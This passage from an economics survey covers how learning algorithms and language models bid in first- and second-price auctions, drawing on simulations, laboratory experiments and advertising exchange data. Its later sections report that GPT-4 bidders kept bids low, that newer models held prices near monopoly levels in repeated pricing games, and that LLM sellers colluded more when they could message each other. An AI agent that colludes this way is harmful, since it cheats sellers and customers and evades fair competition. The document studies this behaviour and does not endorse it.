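Banchio and Skrzypacz favour the explanation that a first-price winner has a reason to lower its bid and a second-price winner doesn't. They tested it by adding an artificial push toward low bids. Each program chose the lowest bid whose estimated payoff was within 0.3 of its highest estimate, with a probability that started at 62 percent and declined over time. Bids then tended to settle below 0.95 under both rules, though the results still differed between the two.

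This push can take a program's bid all the way down to 0.05. When both programs bid 0.95, each earns 0.025 on average, so the estimate for that bid is around 2.5. A losing bid earns nothing in the current round but lets the program return to 0.95 in the next, so its estimate settles near 0.99 × 2.5 = 2.475, well within 0.3 of the best estimate. The test shows that a strong enough downward push can produce low second-price bids, but it gives only indirect evidence that second-price bids normally stay high because there is no such push.

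### A cycle from 0.30 to 0.35 and back

The best evidence for their explanation is how the bids move in a first-price auction. Suppose programs A and B both bid 0.30, so each has an estimate of about 35 for that bid. Now and then A tries 0.35, wins and earns 0.65. Each trial moves its estimate for 0.35 a little closer to

0.65 + 0.99 × 35 = 35.3.

That's higher than 35, so A will eventually switch, but it may take a long time. If A explores once in a thousand auctions, it tries 0.35 only about once in 19,000. Starting from an estimate of 34, it would need about 29 trials, or around 550,000 auctions, although a run of lost ties at 0.30 could make it switch sooner.

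After A switches to 0.35, B loses every auction, and its estimate for 0.30 falls until some other bid has a higher estimate. B keeps losing if it tries a lower bid, but if it tries 0.40, it wins and A starts losing. The bids can settle again only when both programs make the same bid.

Suppose both bid 0.35. Each now earns 0.325 on average, so the estimate for 0.35 moves toward 32.5. But A has hardly used 0.30 since it switched, so its estimate for that bid is still close to 35, and it tries 0.30 again. B's estimate for 0.30 has fallen somewhat, but it can also end up above the estimate for 0.35. If both return at about the same time, they tie at 0.30 and their old estimates turn out to be right. If only one returns, it loses and the bidders keep trying other bids.

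In a run that Banchio and Skrzypacz plot, the programs bid 0.20 for a long time while their estimated values of bidding 0.25 and 0.30 slowly rise. When these exceed the estimate for 0.20, the programs briefly explore other bids, and then both bid 0.30. They return to low bids because each still has a high estimate for them from the last time both bid low, not because either is punishing the other.

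### Why the second-price winner stays put

Outdated estimates can tempt second-price programs to return to low bids too. The difference lies in what the higher bidder earns when the two bids are unequal. Suppose B bids 0.30 and A can choose its bid freely:

| A's bid | A's average profit, first-price | A's average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
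| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Suppose A has jumped to 0.60, an example from Banchio and Skrzypacz. Under both rules, B is losing and would gain by bidding at least 0.60. Under the first-price rule, A would also gain by lowering its bid to 0.35, so the two programs may meet at a bid well below 0.60. Under the second-price rule, A earns 0.70 from any bid above 0.30, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid, and any adjustment has to come from B raising its own.

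Now suppose both programs bid 0.60 and B goes back to 0.30 because that bid used to be profitable. Under the second-price rule, A's profit rises from an average of 0.20 to 0.70, which greatly raises A's estimate for 0.60. Under the first-price rule, A's profit rises only to 0.40, and A could still do better by lowering its bid too. So under the second-price rule, a program that returns to a low bid alone makes its rival more likely to keep bidding high.

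The same thing happens at the top of the grid. If B tries 0.50 while A bids 0.95, A can gain in a first-price auction by dropping to 0.55. In a second-price auction, A already pays only 0.50, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid.

With multiplicative weights and unequal values, the same indifference left the seller with a low price, because the loser couldn't profitably match the winner's bid. When both values are 1, the loser can always profit by matching it, until both programs bid 0.95. The second-price result in these simulations therefore depends heavily on the bidders having equal values.

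### Telling losers what they missed

First-price programs also become competitive if they can learn about all their bids at once. Banchio and Skrzypacz let each program see its rival's bid after every auction and work out what each of the 19 bids would have earned. The program then updates every estimate:

new Q(b) = (1 − η) × old Q(b) + η × (R(b) + γ × highest Q), for every b,

where R(b) is what b would have earned against the rival's actual bid. This is synchronous updating, and it needs the kind of feedback that Google gives advertisers.

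Once the two programs have moved from 0.30 to 0.35, each learns that 0.30 would have earned nothing. The estimate for 0.30 falls quickly, so neither program has an incentive to return to it. Each also learns that 0.40 would have earned 0.60 instead of an average of 0.325, so the bids climb again. In 500 runs, almost all the bids ended up near the top of the grid. A random experiment sometimes brought both programs down, but they soon outbid each other step by step back to the top.

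Synchronous programs do not account for the possibility that both will return to 0.30 together. An asynchronous program does so by accident, because its old estimate for 0.30 comes from a time when both bid low. Synchronous programs have more information and so better judge the effect of changing their own bid, but in this case that leaves them worse off.

The seller can only provide the information. If the advertisers' programs don't use it to update their other estimates, nothing changes.

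### More bidders, reserve prices and outsiders

Adding a third program raised first-price bids but didn't always restore competition. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, some runs ended at the competitive bid of 0.95. When Banchio and Skrzypacz raised the discount factor to 0.999, that group of runs disappeared, although the average bid was still higher than with two programs. The second-price programs stayed at 0.95 with both discount factors.

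In the first-price auctions, a reserve price of 0.20 removed the lowest outcomes but did not make the programs compete. The distribution of final bids looked much like the original with everything below 0.20 cut off. The reserve did not push all the bids up by a similar amount, as a seller might have hoped.

One reason is that bids below the reserve can help the programs coordinate. When a rival bids at random on the original grid, a bid of 0.05 almost never wins, so a program quickly stops bidding it. Banchio and Skrzypacz added bids from −0.30 to 0, which could never win. A bid of 0.05 then won almost 30 percent of the time against a random rival, and the first-price programs settled on the lowest positive bids more often. This also helps explain why they usually stopped well above 0.05 in the main simulations, even though both would have earned more at 0.05.

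Outside bidders made a larger difference. Banchio and Skrzypacz added a random bid between 0 and 1 to each auction, to represent other advertisers who come and go. The two programs in the first-price auction then mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65. With perfect coordination, both would have bid 0.50, because a shared bid of b beats the outsider with probability b, so their joint profit is about b × (1 − b), which is highest at b = 0.50.

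Banchio and Skrzypacz conclude that the outsider significantly reduces the gains from collusion. The outsider does reduce the available profit, but the first-price programs still earn most of what remains. Their joint profit is about 0.24 at a bid of 0.60 and 0.23 at 0.65, compared with a maximum of 0.25. It would be less than 0.05 if both bid 0.95. The second-price programs again bid 0.95.

### The theory of spontaneous coupling

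Two programs with 19 estimates each are too complicated to analyse exactly. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study the same kind of cycle in a simpler game. Two players each have $2 and choose whether to keep it or put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, the payoffs are:

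| | Other player invests | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| Keep | 3.80 | 2.00 |

Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, so keeping is a strictly dominant strategy. But both earn more if both invest than if both keep, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If dominance were enough to guide Q-learners, they would always learn to keep the money.

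Learning programs often don't settle on keeping. With 10 percent exploration and a high value of g, Banchio and Mantegazza's programs invested most of the time. Occasionally one learned that keeping earned more and switched, and the other soon followed. Both then earned less, but neither tried investing often enough to learn how badly it does against a rival that keeps. Their estimates for investing were still high from when both had invested, so they went back to it together.

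Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs explore independently, but their estimates move together because each program's payoff depends on what the other is doing. To analyse it, they let the updates become very small and very frequent, so that random jumps turn into smooth paths described by differential equations. If both programs start with the same estimates, investing can survive only when the exploration rate is below

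1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The threshold is about 18 percent for g = 1.2 and about 67 percent for g = 1.8, which is far more than the 10 percent or less that researchers usually choose. Assuming equal starting estimates makes the mathematics manageable, but simulations show similar cycles without this assumption. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses further simulations to extend the analysis to players with different exploration rates.

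The problem arises because the programs learn about different actions at different speeds. With 10 percent exploration, a program that prefers investing updates its estimate for investing in 95 percent of rounds and its estimate for keeping in only 5 percent. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if a program learns about all its actions at the same speed, and its rivals keep using all of theirs at least occasionally, it learns the dominant strategy. Synchronous updating equalizes the speeds, as does giving extra weight to results from rarely tried actions, which the advertiser can do without the seller's help.

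#### A second-price auction with two bids

This theory makes the second-price simulations look less reassuring. If the only available bids are 0.05 and 0.95, the second-price auction is also a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each bidder earns 0.475 on average if both bid low and 0.025 if both bid high. If only one bids high, it earns 0.95 and the other earns nothing.

Banchio and Mantegazza's method applies to this auction, though they don't analyse it themselves. With these payoffs, their equations imply that low bidding can persist whenever the bidders explore less than about 40 percent of the time. At the exploration rates in the auction simulations, the bidders would bid low almost all the time, provided they started with suitable estimates.

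The number of available bids may help explain why second-price programs compete on the full grid. With only two bids, programs that give up on the high bid must both bid 0.05. With 19, they have to find the same low bid at about the same time, and the higher bidder has no incentive to come down to the lower bid. This fits Banchio and Skrzypacz's explanation and suggests that having a dominant strategy isn't what protects the second-price seller.

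#### Splitting the market for keywords

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated a second-price market where coupling does occur. Two advertisers compete for three search keywords, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. Each advertiser's value per click is a random number between 1 and 2, redrawn for every auction, and the reserve price is 1. An advertiser's ad gets a click every time on its own brand's keyword, 60 percent of the time on the neutral one and 20 percent of the time on its rival's.

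The Q-learners in this market choose only which keywords to enter, and then bid their true value. Entering all three is the dominant strategy, because winning never loses money. In 32 of 50 runs, both learned to do that. In the other 18, each stayed out of the auction for its rival's brand, which doubled each advertiser's average profit per round from 0.30 to 0.60.

However, the seller in this example earns more when the advertisers split the market. When both advertisers enter every auction, the average price is 1.33 per click, but half the time a brand's keyword goes to the other advertiser, whose ad rarely gets a click. The seller earns about 2.4 per round from the three keywords. When they split the market, the price of the brand keywords falls to 1 per click, but the ads on those keywords get many more clicks, and the seller earns about 2.8. The simulation is still good evidence that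 Q-learners can fail to follow a dominant strategy under the second-price rule, even when values are redrawn.

### What truthful auctions still need

Banchio and Mantegazza conclude that making truthful bidding a dominant strategy isn't enough when the bidders are learners, and that the seller should also give each bidder enough information to calculate the payoff of every other bid it could have made. They prove that this is possible in any auction where truthful bidding is dominant, and that the minimum information needed is a menu of the outcomes the bidder could have had, with the price of each.

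With a single item, the menu is the lowest bid that would have won. A second-price winner already knows this from the price it paid, so the seller only has to tell the loser the winning bid. With two advertising slots sold under an extension of Vickrey's rule, a losing bidder needs to know the two winning bids but not the other losing bids.

This appears to conflict with Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price result. Their bidders have full feedback and learn about every bid at the same speed, but the price averages only 0.27. One reason for the difference is that the theorem requires rivals to keep making all possible bids, whereas Kolumbus and Nisan's high-value bidder soon stops making losing bids.

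In Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem, a program has learned the truthful bid if that bid always has the highest estimate from some point on. A Q-learner will then make that bid except when it explores. Multiplicative weights only makes bids with higher weights more likely, so the truthful bid can have the highest weight while the program still bids lower most of the time. Feedback is therefore more useful to a seller whose bidders always choose the bid with the highest estimate than to one whose bidders randomize among bids.

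### Unequal values and bidders with memory

Banchio and Skrzypacz tried one case of unequal values, with one program valuing the item at 1 and the other at 0.83. First-price bids remained low, while second-price bids concentrated around 0.83, the price that truthful bidding would produce. The low-value program couldn't settle on a bid, because every bid earned it nothing or lost money, but the seller seems to have done reasonably well.

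That's a better result than multiplicative weights gave with values of 1 and 0.5. The long initial exploration may have helped, since Feng and colleagues found that enough random bidding leads learners to bid truthfully. The values were also much closer together. Banchio and Skrzypacz don't report the average second-price revenue for this case or test a larger gap, so it's hard to know how far the result extends. They also describe the effect of values that change between auctions as an important open question.

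Other researchers are cautious about applying the results to real markets. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* ties the revenue gap to specific versions of Q-learning with symmetric bidders. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) notes that all the evidence for the gap came from Q-learners, whereas the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms are devoted mostly to spreading a fixed budget across auctions.

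The lack of memory may matter most under the second-price rule, where turn-taking needs little patience. Banchio and Skrzypacz left memory out because they wanted to know whether even simple programs would bid low, and because programs with memory are much harder to analyse.

*Market Design for AI Algorithms*, a short survey by Banchio and Skrzypacz from December 2022, describes simulations by Decarolis and colleagues in which bidders remembered past play. The bidders were advertisers competing for slots under two rules related to the second-price auction. When the seller gave them more detailed information, the advertisers tended to earn more and the seller less. This fits Banchio and Skrzypacz's warning that feedback could backfire once bidders have memory.

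## Laboratory evidence from language models and people

A Q-learner learns what a bid earns by making it, without considering the auction's rules. People and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the rules before they bid. If bidders underbid in second-price auctions because they don't see that truthful bidding is best, those that can reason about the rules should underbid less.

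But a bidder that understands the rules may still bid low on purpose, because it expects its rival to do the same in return. This reason doesn't apply in a single auction without communication, because the rival has no later chance to reciprocate. Low second-price bids in one-shot experiments are therefore mistakes, while those in repeated auctions could be mistakes or coordination.

### Language models in a single auction

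Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four language models released in 2024 and early 2025. In each sealed-bid auction, three bidders received random values between $0 and $49, read the rules, wrote a short plan and submitted a bid. In a second version, the price rose from zero in small steps, and each bidder chose at every step whether to stay or leave, without learning when the others left. The last remaining bidder paid the price at which the final rival dropped out, so the payment rule was the same.

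The models bid too low on average in both versions, but much less so with the rising price:

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed second-price | Average bid minus value, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

With truthful bidders, the seller would receive about $24.50 on average. If every bidder bid $3.30 below its value, as GPT-4o did on average, the price would fall by the same amount, or 13 percent.

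Shengwu Li explained in *Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms* (2017) why a rising-price auction is easier for bidders than a sealed-bid one. Suppose a bidder's value is 30 and the price has reached 20. Leaving earns it zero, and planning to stay until 30 earns it at least zero, so it has no reason to leave. With sealed bids, a truthful bid of 30 may earn nothing, while a bid of 20 may earn a large profit if the rivals bid very little. To see that 30 is better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

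The models' mistake is visible in their written plans. They most often planned to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only under the first-price rule. GPT-4o intended to bid below value in 66 percent of its first-price plans and 68 percent of its second-price plans. Across all the prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried, it bid about 82 percent of its value under the first-price rule and 88 percent under the second-price rule.

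This habit reduces the seller's revenue only under the second-price rule. In equilibrium, three first-price bidders would each bid two thirds of their value, so a bid of 82 percent is too high. If GPT-4o's bids were exactly proportional to its values, the seller would receive about $30 under the first-price rule and $22 under the second-price rule, compared with $24.50 under either rule in equilibrium.

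### What brings the bids closer to value

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed second-price auction and changed only the text that came with it. The table gives the average size of the error, whether the bid was too high or too low, across all four models:

| Added text | Average error without it | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bid wins and if it loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
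| Says that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks the bidder to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the bidder to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two texts state the central point of Vickrey's argument, and both helped the models bid better. Both effects were statistically significant as planned comparisons but narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold after a correction for all 20 texts in the study. Asking the models to think about their rivals made them bid worse, although this would be sensible advice in a first-price auction.

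The plans did not reliably show whether a text had worked. None of the 600 plans written after the second text repeated its point in recognisable words, even though the bids improved. Asking about the worst case produced many more plans that discussed it, but no clear change in the bids. A seller who wants to know whether bidders understand the rule should therefore look at their bids.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, which first appeared in 2024, Shah, Zhu and colleagues described the sealed bid to language models as an automatic exit price in a rising auction. With this description, GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent of the average value, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 8.1 to 7.1 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had been the most accurate of the three, but its error rose from 5.0 to 9.3 percent.

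More capable models hardly need this help. Zhu and colleagues ran the sealed second-price auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found an average error of only three cents. Many of the models' plans included a formal argument that truthful bidding is weakly dominant.

One change of wording still increased some models' errors. When the instructions described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. The model often worked out the first-price equilibrium correctly and then used it in a second-price auction. If all three bidders did this, each would bid two thirds of its value and the seller would lose a third of its revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got worse, but the two GPT-5 models did not. A similar description had no reliable effect on people in an experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues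 (2023), which Shah and colleagues cite.

### People err in the other direction

Human bidders also miss the dominant strategy, but they usually bid too much. In *Independent private value auctions* (1993), John Kagel and Dan Levin paid people according to their profits in laboratory auctions. Shah and colleagues report that under the second-price rule in these auctions, 67 percent of bids were above value, 27 percent were at value and 6 percent were below. In Li's experiment, about half of the bidders in sealed second-price auctions were truthful and about 40 percent bid too high. In auctions with a rising price, about two thirds were truthful.

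Overbidding is hard to unlearn from experience, because a bidder that bids slightly above its value rarely loses money by doing so. The mistake raises the seller's revenue while it lasts.

Shah and colleagues compared people with five language models under the first-price and second-price rules. They measured the average distance between a bid and the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The theoretical bid is the bidder's value under the second-price rule and the equilibrium bid under the first-price rule. The human figures are rough because Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct the bids from published summary statistics.

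| Bidders | First-price error | Second-price error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

Llama-3-8B, a small model, did badly under both rules. The second-price rule was clearly easier for people and for the three larger models that don't reason at length before answering. This supports part of the usual case for the rule, that bidders find a dominant strategy more easily than an equilibrium.

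Whether the seller gains from these errors depends on their direction, not their size. When people erred, they mostly bid too high under both rules. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too high under the first-price rule and too low under the second-price rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model that, like people, mostly bid too high under both. So a seller can't use human experiments to predict whether a language model's mistakes will raise or lower revenue.

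### Repeated auctions between language models

The best-known repeated experiment tested only the first-price rule. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 bid against each other in runs of 300 auctions (data from March 2024). Both bidders had the same value throughout, as in the Q-learning simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz. After each auction, each bidder learned whether it had won and the lowest bid that would have won. Before bidding again, it saw its results from the last 100 auctions and its own notes.

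Fish and colleagues told every bidder to maximise long-run profit and to explore strategies. In 12 runs, they also told bidders that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when the bidder wins. In the other 12, they instead added that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true under the first-price rule, and neither mentions cooperation.

With the reminder about winning, the bidders bid close to their full value, and each earned an average of 0.6 percent of that value. With the reminder about payments, they often bid well below their value, and each earned an average of 11.5 percent of it. One of the two always bought the item, so the seller received the rest of its value, about 99 percent in the first case and 77 percent in the second.

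The feedback was similar to the kind that made Q-learners competitive when they used it to update their estimates for every bid, but here it wasn't enough to make the bidding competitive. Suppose the value is 1 and both bidders bid 0.77. Each earns 0.115 on average, but a bidder that raised its bid to 0.78 would win every auction and earn 0.22 each time. The bidder can see from the lowest winning bid how little more it would need to bid.

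A bidder might pass up this profit to avoid a response from its rival, or because its instructions made it focus on low payments. Fish and colleagues did not test these explanations in auctions, but they did in their main experiments, where the models set prices for competing firms. When they replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, the agent set higher prices. Avoiding a rival's response was therefore at least part of the reason for high prices in that setting.

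The experiment didn't include a second-price auction, so it can't show whether the second-price rule would have protected the seller. Changing only the payment rule wouldn't be a fair test, because the instructions remind bidders that lower bids lead to lower payments, which would then be false.

There is some reason to expect bidders in such a test to coordinate on low bids. Unlike Q-learners without memory, they have a record of past auctions and can plan for later ones. They could therefore learn to take turns winning even if they understand Vickrey's argument, and doing so requires very little patience under the second-price rule.

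Better reasoning hasn't stopped language models from keeping prices high in repeated pricing games. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in the one-shot equilibrium and 1.92 for a monopolist. GPT-5 makes almost no mistakes in a single second-price auction, but a model can play a one-shot game that well and still keep prices high when the game repeats.

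#### Tests of both rules

Few studies have language models bid repeatedly under both auction rules, and those that exist give bidders little chance to coordinate. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, ran 20-round auctions with ten copies of GPT-3.5 and redrew their values in each round. The bidders generally bid below value under both rules. But the instructions didn't allow bids above value, so any mistake in the second-price auctions had to be an underbid. The low bids may simply reflect a default tendency to underbid, which GPT-4o also showed in single auctions.

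Shah and colleagues ran 15 rounds under each rule with GPT-4o bidders. They showed the bidders all earlier bids, told them to maximise long-run profit, and reminded them that their values would change every round. Under the first-price rule, the average error was 25.2 percent in both the first five and the last five rounds. Under the second-price rule, it rose from 12.8 to 14.5 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

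This is mild evidence against bids falling quickly to low levels. The evidence is stronger for the second-price rule, where GPT-4o already bid too low and a further fall would have increased the error. First-price bids started above the equilibrium, so they could have fallen some way below it without changing the average error. The test was also short, at fifteen rounds, and letting a rival win at random is costly when values are redrawn.

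Coordination also depends on the number of bidders. Tolety's *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied language models in repeated Dutch auctions, where bidders decide when to accept an offer from a platform. The first to accept gets the posted terms, so the format is closer to a first-price auction than to a second-price one. In small groups, the models coordinated on when to accept, without communicating, but they returned to competing as the number of bidders grew. Tests of the second-price rule with ten bidders may therefore miss coordination that would appear with two.

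Language models can take a rival's likely response into account under rules close to the second-price one. Shah and colleagues simulated an eBay-style auction in which the platform raised each bidder's offer only as far as needed to keep it in the lead, up to a maximum that the bidder set. When the auction ended at a fixed time, the winner made its final increase in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 runs, which left rivals no time to reply. When a late bid extended the auction, this happened in only 2 of 30 runs. The models adjusted their timing to what a rival could do next, though waiting isn't the same as agreeing to bid low.

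### When bidders can talk

Communication makes deliberate coordination easier to identify. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets in which language models acted as both buyers and sellers, and the price of each trade was halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. Mixing different models didn't reliably prevent this, so a seller of advertising could still face collusion even if its customers use different software. But the study doesn't compare the first-price and second-price rules.

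Experiments with people do compare the two rules, and they give less support than ring theory does to the idea that first-price auctions are harder to rig. Agranov and Yariv found that communication and side payments had similar effects under both rules. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan (2017), in *Collusion and information revelation in auctions*, tested a setting in which theory predicted that bidders would not collude under the first-price rule, but bidders colluded no less than under the second-price rule.

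Failed attempts to collude also hurt the seller in the first-price auction in that experiment. A bidder can learn something about its rival's value from a refused offer, and in a first-price auction it can use this to decide how far below its own value to bid. In a single second-price auction, a bidder that understands the rule has no use for this information.

Hu, Offerman and Onderstal (2011), in *Fighting collusion in auctions*, compared the first-price rule with an open ascending auction and with the Amsterdam auction, which pays a premium to the highest losing bidder. They found the least collusion in the Amsterdam auction. Unlike the ordinary second-price rule, the premium gives a bidder who expects to lose a reason to push up the price.

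## Evidence from advertising markets

Between 2017 and 2019, the exchanges that auction display advertising, such as banners on web pages, moved from the second-price rule to the first-price rule. Average prices rose after the switch, though in some cases only for a few weeks. In the simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz, by contrast, sellers earned much less under the first-price rule than under the second-price rule. The market data don't show whether bidders coordinated under either rule.

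### Why the exchanges switched

The exchanges had reasons other than fear of coordination for switching to first-price auctions. Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021) report in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* that publishers, the websites selling the space, often saw a large gap between the top two bids in second-price auctions, sometimes as much as 70 percent. Publishers responded with price floors that software adjusted in real time. Advertisers then suspected sellers of setting some floors after seeing the bids. In a first-price auction, a floor set that way can't raise the price the winner pays, because the winner already pays its own bid.

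A gap of 70 percent could result from losing bidders drifting into low bids, or from truthful bidding when only one advertiser badly wants to reach a particular user, which is common with targeted advertising.

Google was the last major exchange to switch to first-price auctions, according to AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction*. Google scheduled 10 percent of buyers' traffic to move in the week of July 29, 2019, and Google's release notes (2019) date the main transition to October. Up to 3 percent of traffic stayed under the second-price rule until December so that Google could monitor performance. The change did not apply to ads on Google Search or YouTube.

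Google changed the feedback it gave buyers when it changed the payment rule. Some buyers had chosen not to share or receive bid data, but Google planned to require all buyers to share and receive it. After each auction, buyers would learn the minimum bid that would have won. Lahaie, Schaeffer and Zhou (2025), in *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising*, explain that this minimum is the second-highest bid for the winner and the highest bid for everyone else. Such feedback was enough to make simulated Q-learners competitive in first-price auctions when they used it, so comparing Google's prices before and after the switch can't isolate the effect of the payment rule.

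### Prices after the switch

Goke and colleagues (latest version July 2026) used daily records from the exchange Xandr of how much each publisher earned from each bidder and how many impressions (single showings of an ad) it sold. Publishers switched away from the second-price rule in four batches, so Goke and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those still using it.

The first method subtracts the price change at the comparison publishers from the price change at the publishers that switched. The second also gives more weight to comparison publishers whose earlier prices had moved similarly to those of the publishers that switched.

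| Date of switch | Publishers that switched | Initial price rise, first method | Initial price rise, second method | Later prices, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Still higher after 10 weeks |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | Near the old level after about 10 weeks |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | Near the old level after about 15 weeks |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | No clear change | Too noisy to tell |

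Goke and colleagues think many bidders shaded too little at first and then learned. If all bidders had shaded correctly from the first day, prices would have moved straight to their new level and stayed there. Differences between bidders support their view. After the 2017 switch, advertisers using Xandr's own bidding program initially paid 39 percent more, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after six days. Other bidders paid 84 percent more, and their increase lasted at least 60 days.

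Goke and colleagues also considered whether fixed budgets could explain the higher prices. If advertisers spend a fixed sum on a publisher and buy fewer impressions, the average price rises. But impressions fell in only one of the four batches, and total revenue fell there too, so fixed budgets can't be the whole explanation.

The initial jump in price is weak evidence about whether second-price bids had been too low. Suppose two bidders have values of 1 and 0.5 and keep their bids unchanged on the day of the switch to first-price auctions. The price rises whether or not they had been bidding truthfully. If both had been truthful, it rises from 0.50 to 1. If the low-value bidder had been bidding 0.27, it rises from 0.27 to the high-value bidder's bid.

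Prices after bidders have adjusted are more informative. Kolumbus and Nisan's learners with these values end up paying about 0.50 under the first-price rule, so prices should have stayed above their old level if low losing bids had been holding down second-price revenue. In the September 2019 and April 2020 batches, prices returned to roughly that level, which is mild evidence against a large, lasting difference between the rules. Revenue could still have been too low under both rules. The records also omit unsold impressions and reserve prices, either of which might have changed.

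### How individual bidders adjusted

Average prices can return to normal while individual bidders still make large mistakes. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, studied an unnamed platform that switched from second-price to first-price auctions in early 2019. Revenue at one large US website rose for about four weeks, then returned to the level they estimated for the second-price rule.

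They also followed 11 long-running ads from four large bidders, using 19 million bids from one month before to three months after the switch. Bids for these ads fell by only about 5 percent on average, and the price per impression rose by about 35 percent.

To judge whether a bid was too high, Alcobendas and Zeithammer calculated the lowest value that could justify it. Let G(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins. A bidder with value x that prefers b to a bid lower by s must satisfy

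G(b) × (x − b) > G(b − s) × (x − b + s).

Suppose that in a first-price auction a bid of 0.80 wins 30 percent of the time and a bid of 0.60 would win 20 percent. Bidding 0.80 is then more profitable than bidding 0.60 only if the ad space is worth more than 1.20 to the bidder. If the same bidder had offered 1.00 for that space under the second-price rule, Alcobendas and Zeithammer would take 1.00 as its value and conclude that the bidder shaded its first-price bid too little.

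On average, the lowest value that would justify the bids was about 30 percent above the earlier bids, and it did not decline over the three months. Alcobendas and Zeithammer found too little shading for 8 of the 11 ads. Seasonal growth in values is an unlikely explanation, because bids rose by only about 0.03 percent a day after the first week. The bidders also bought more impressions than before, although a bidder that had noticed the higher prices should have bought fewer.

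If these bidders were still overpaying, something else must have brought the website's revenue back down. Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that other bidders may have left or cut their bids too far. Bids that were too high and too low could therefore have cancelled out in the average price.

The test detects only bids that are too high, so it can't identify bids that are too low. For one ad, bids fell to about 70 percent of their earlier level. The test shows no sign of overbidding for that ad, but it can't show whether the bidder shaded its bids by the right amount or by too much.

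The test also assumes that bidders were truthful under the second-price rule. If they had been bidding about 23 percent below value, the same figures could appear even if they didn't overbid after the switch. Kolumbus and Nisan's high-value learner also bids below its value, averaging about 0.75 when its value is 1. Slow adjustment is still the more likely explanation in this market. Alcobendas and Zeithammer cite anecdotal evidence that most of these bidders didn't yet take the reserve price into account, which a first-price bidder needs to do.

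### Inferring values from regret

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) presents a method for estimating bidders' values and applies it to search advertisers on Microsoft's Bing, who keep changing their bids and ads as the market changes. The method assumes only that each advertiser has low regret, meaning that it does almost as well over time as it would have with its best fixed bid. It does not require truthful bidding or equilibrium.

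Suppose an advertiser received 100 clicks for $50. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $74, and a lower one 80 clicks for $34. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks were worth no more than the additional $24 they would have cost, so a click is worth at most $1.20. The last 20 clicks it bought were worth at least the $16 they cost, so a click is worth at least $0.80. If the advertiser may have up to $2 of regret, the range widens to between $0.70 and $1.30. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all possible combinations of value and regret the rationalizable set.

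If some value in this set needs very little regret, the advertiser's bids fit no-regret learning. That doesn't prove that the advertiser uses a no-regret algorithm, or that its bids are competitive. Applying the calculation to cases from earlier sections shows how much can go wrong:

| Case | True value | Values that imply no regret |
|---|---|---|
| Two first-price Q-learners that both bid 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
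| A second-price loser that bids 0.10 against bids of 0.60 or more | 0.50 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Kolumbus and Nisan's four-bid pattern under the first-price rule | 1 | 0.91 to 1.02 |

The Q-learners have high regret because a bid of 0.35 would win every auction. An analyst who assumes their regret is low concludes that the item is worth little to them and that their bids are nearly competitive. The second-price loser has no regret, but the analyst can learn almost nothing about its value from its bids. The method works well only for the four-bid pattern, where it correctly shows that the bidders pay less than half of what the item is worth to them.

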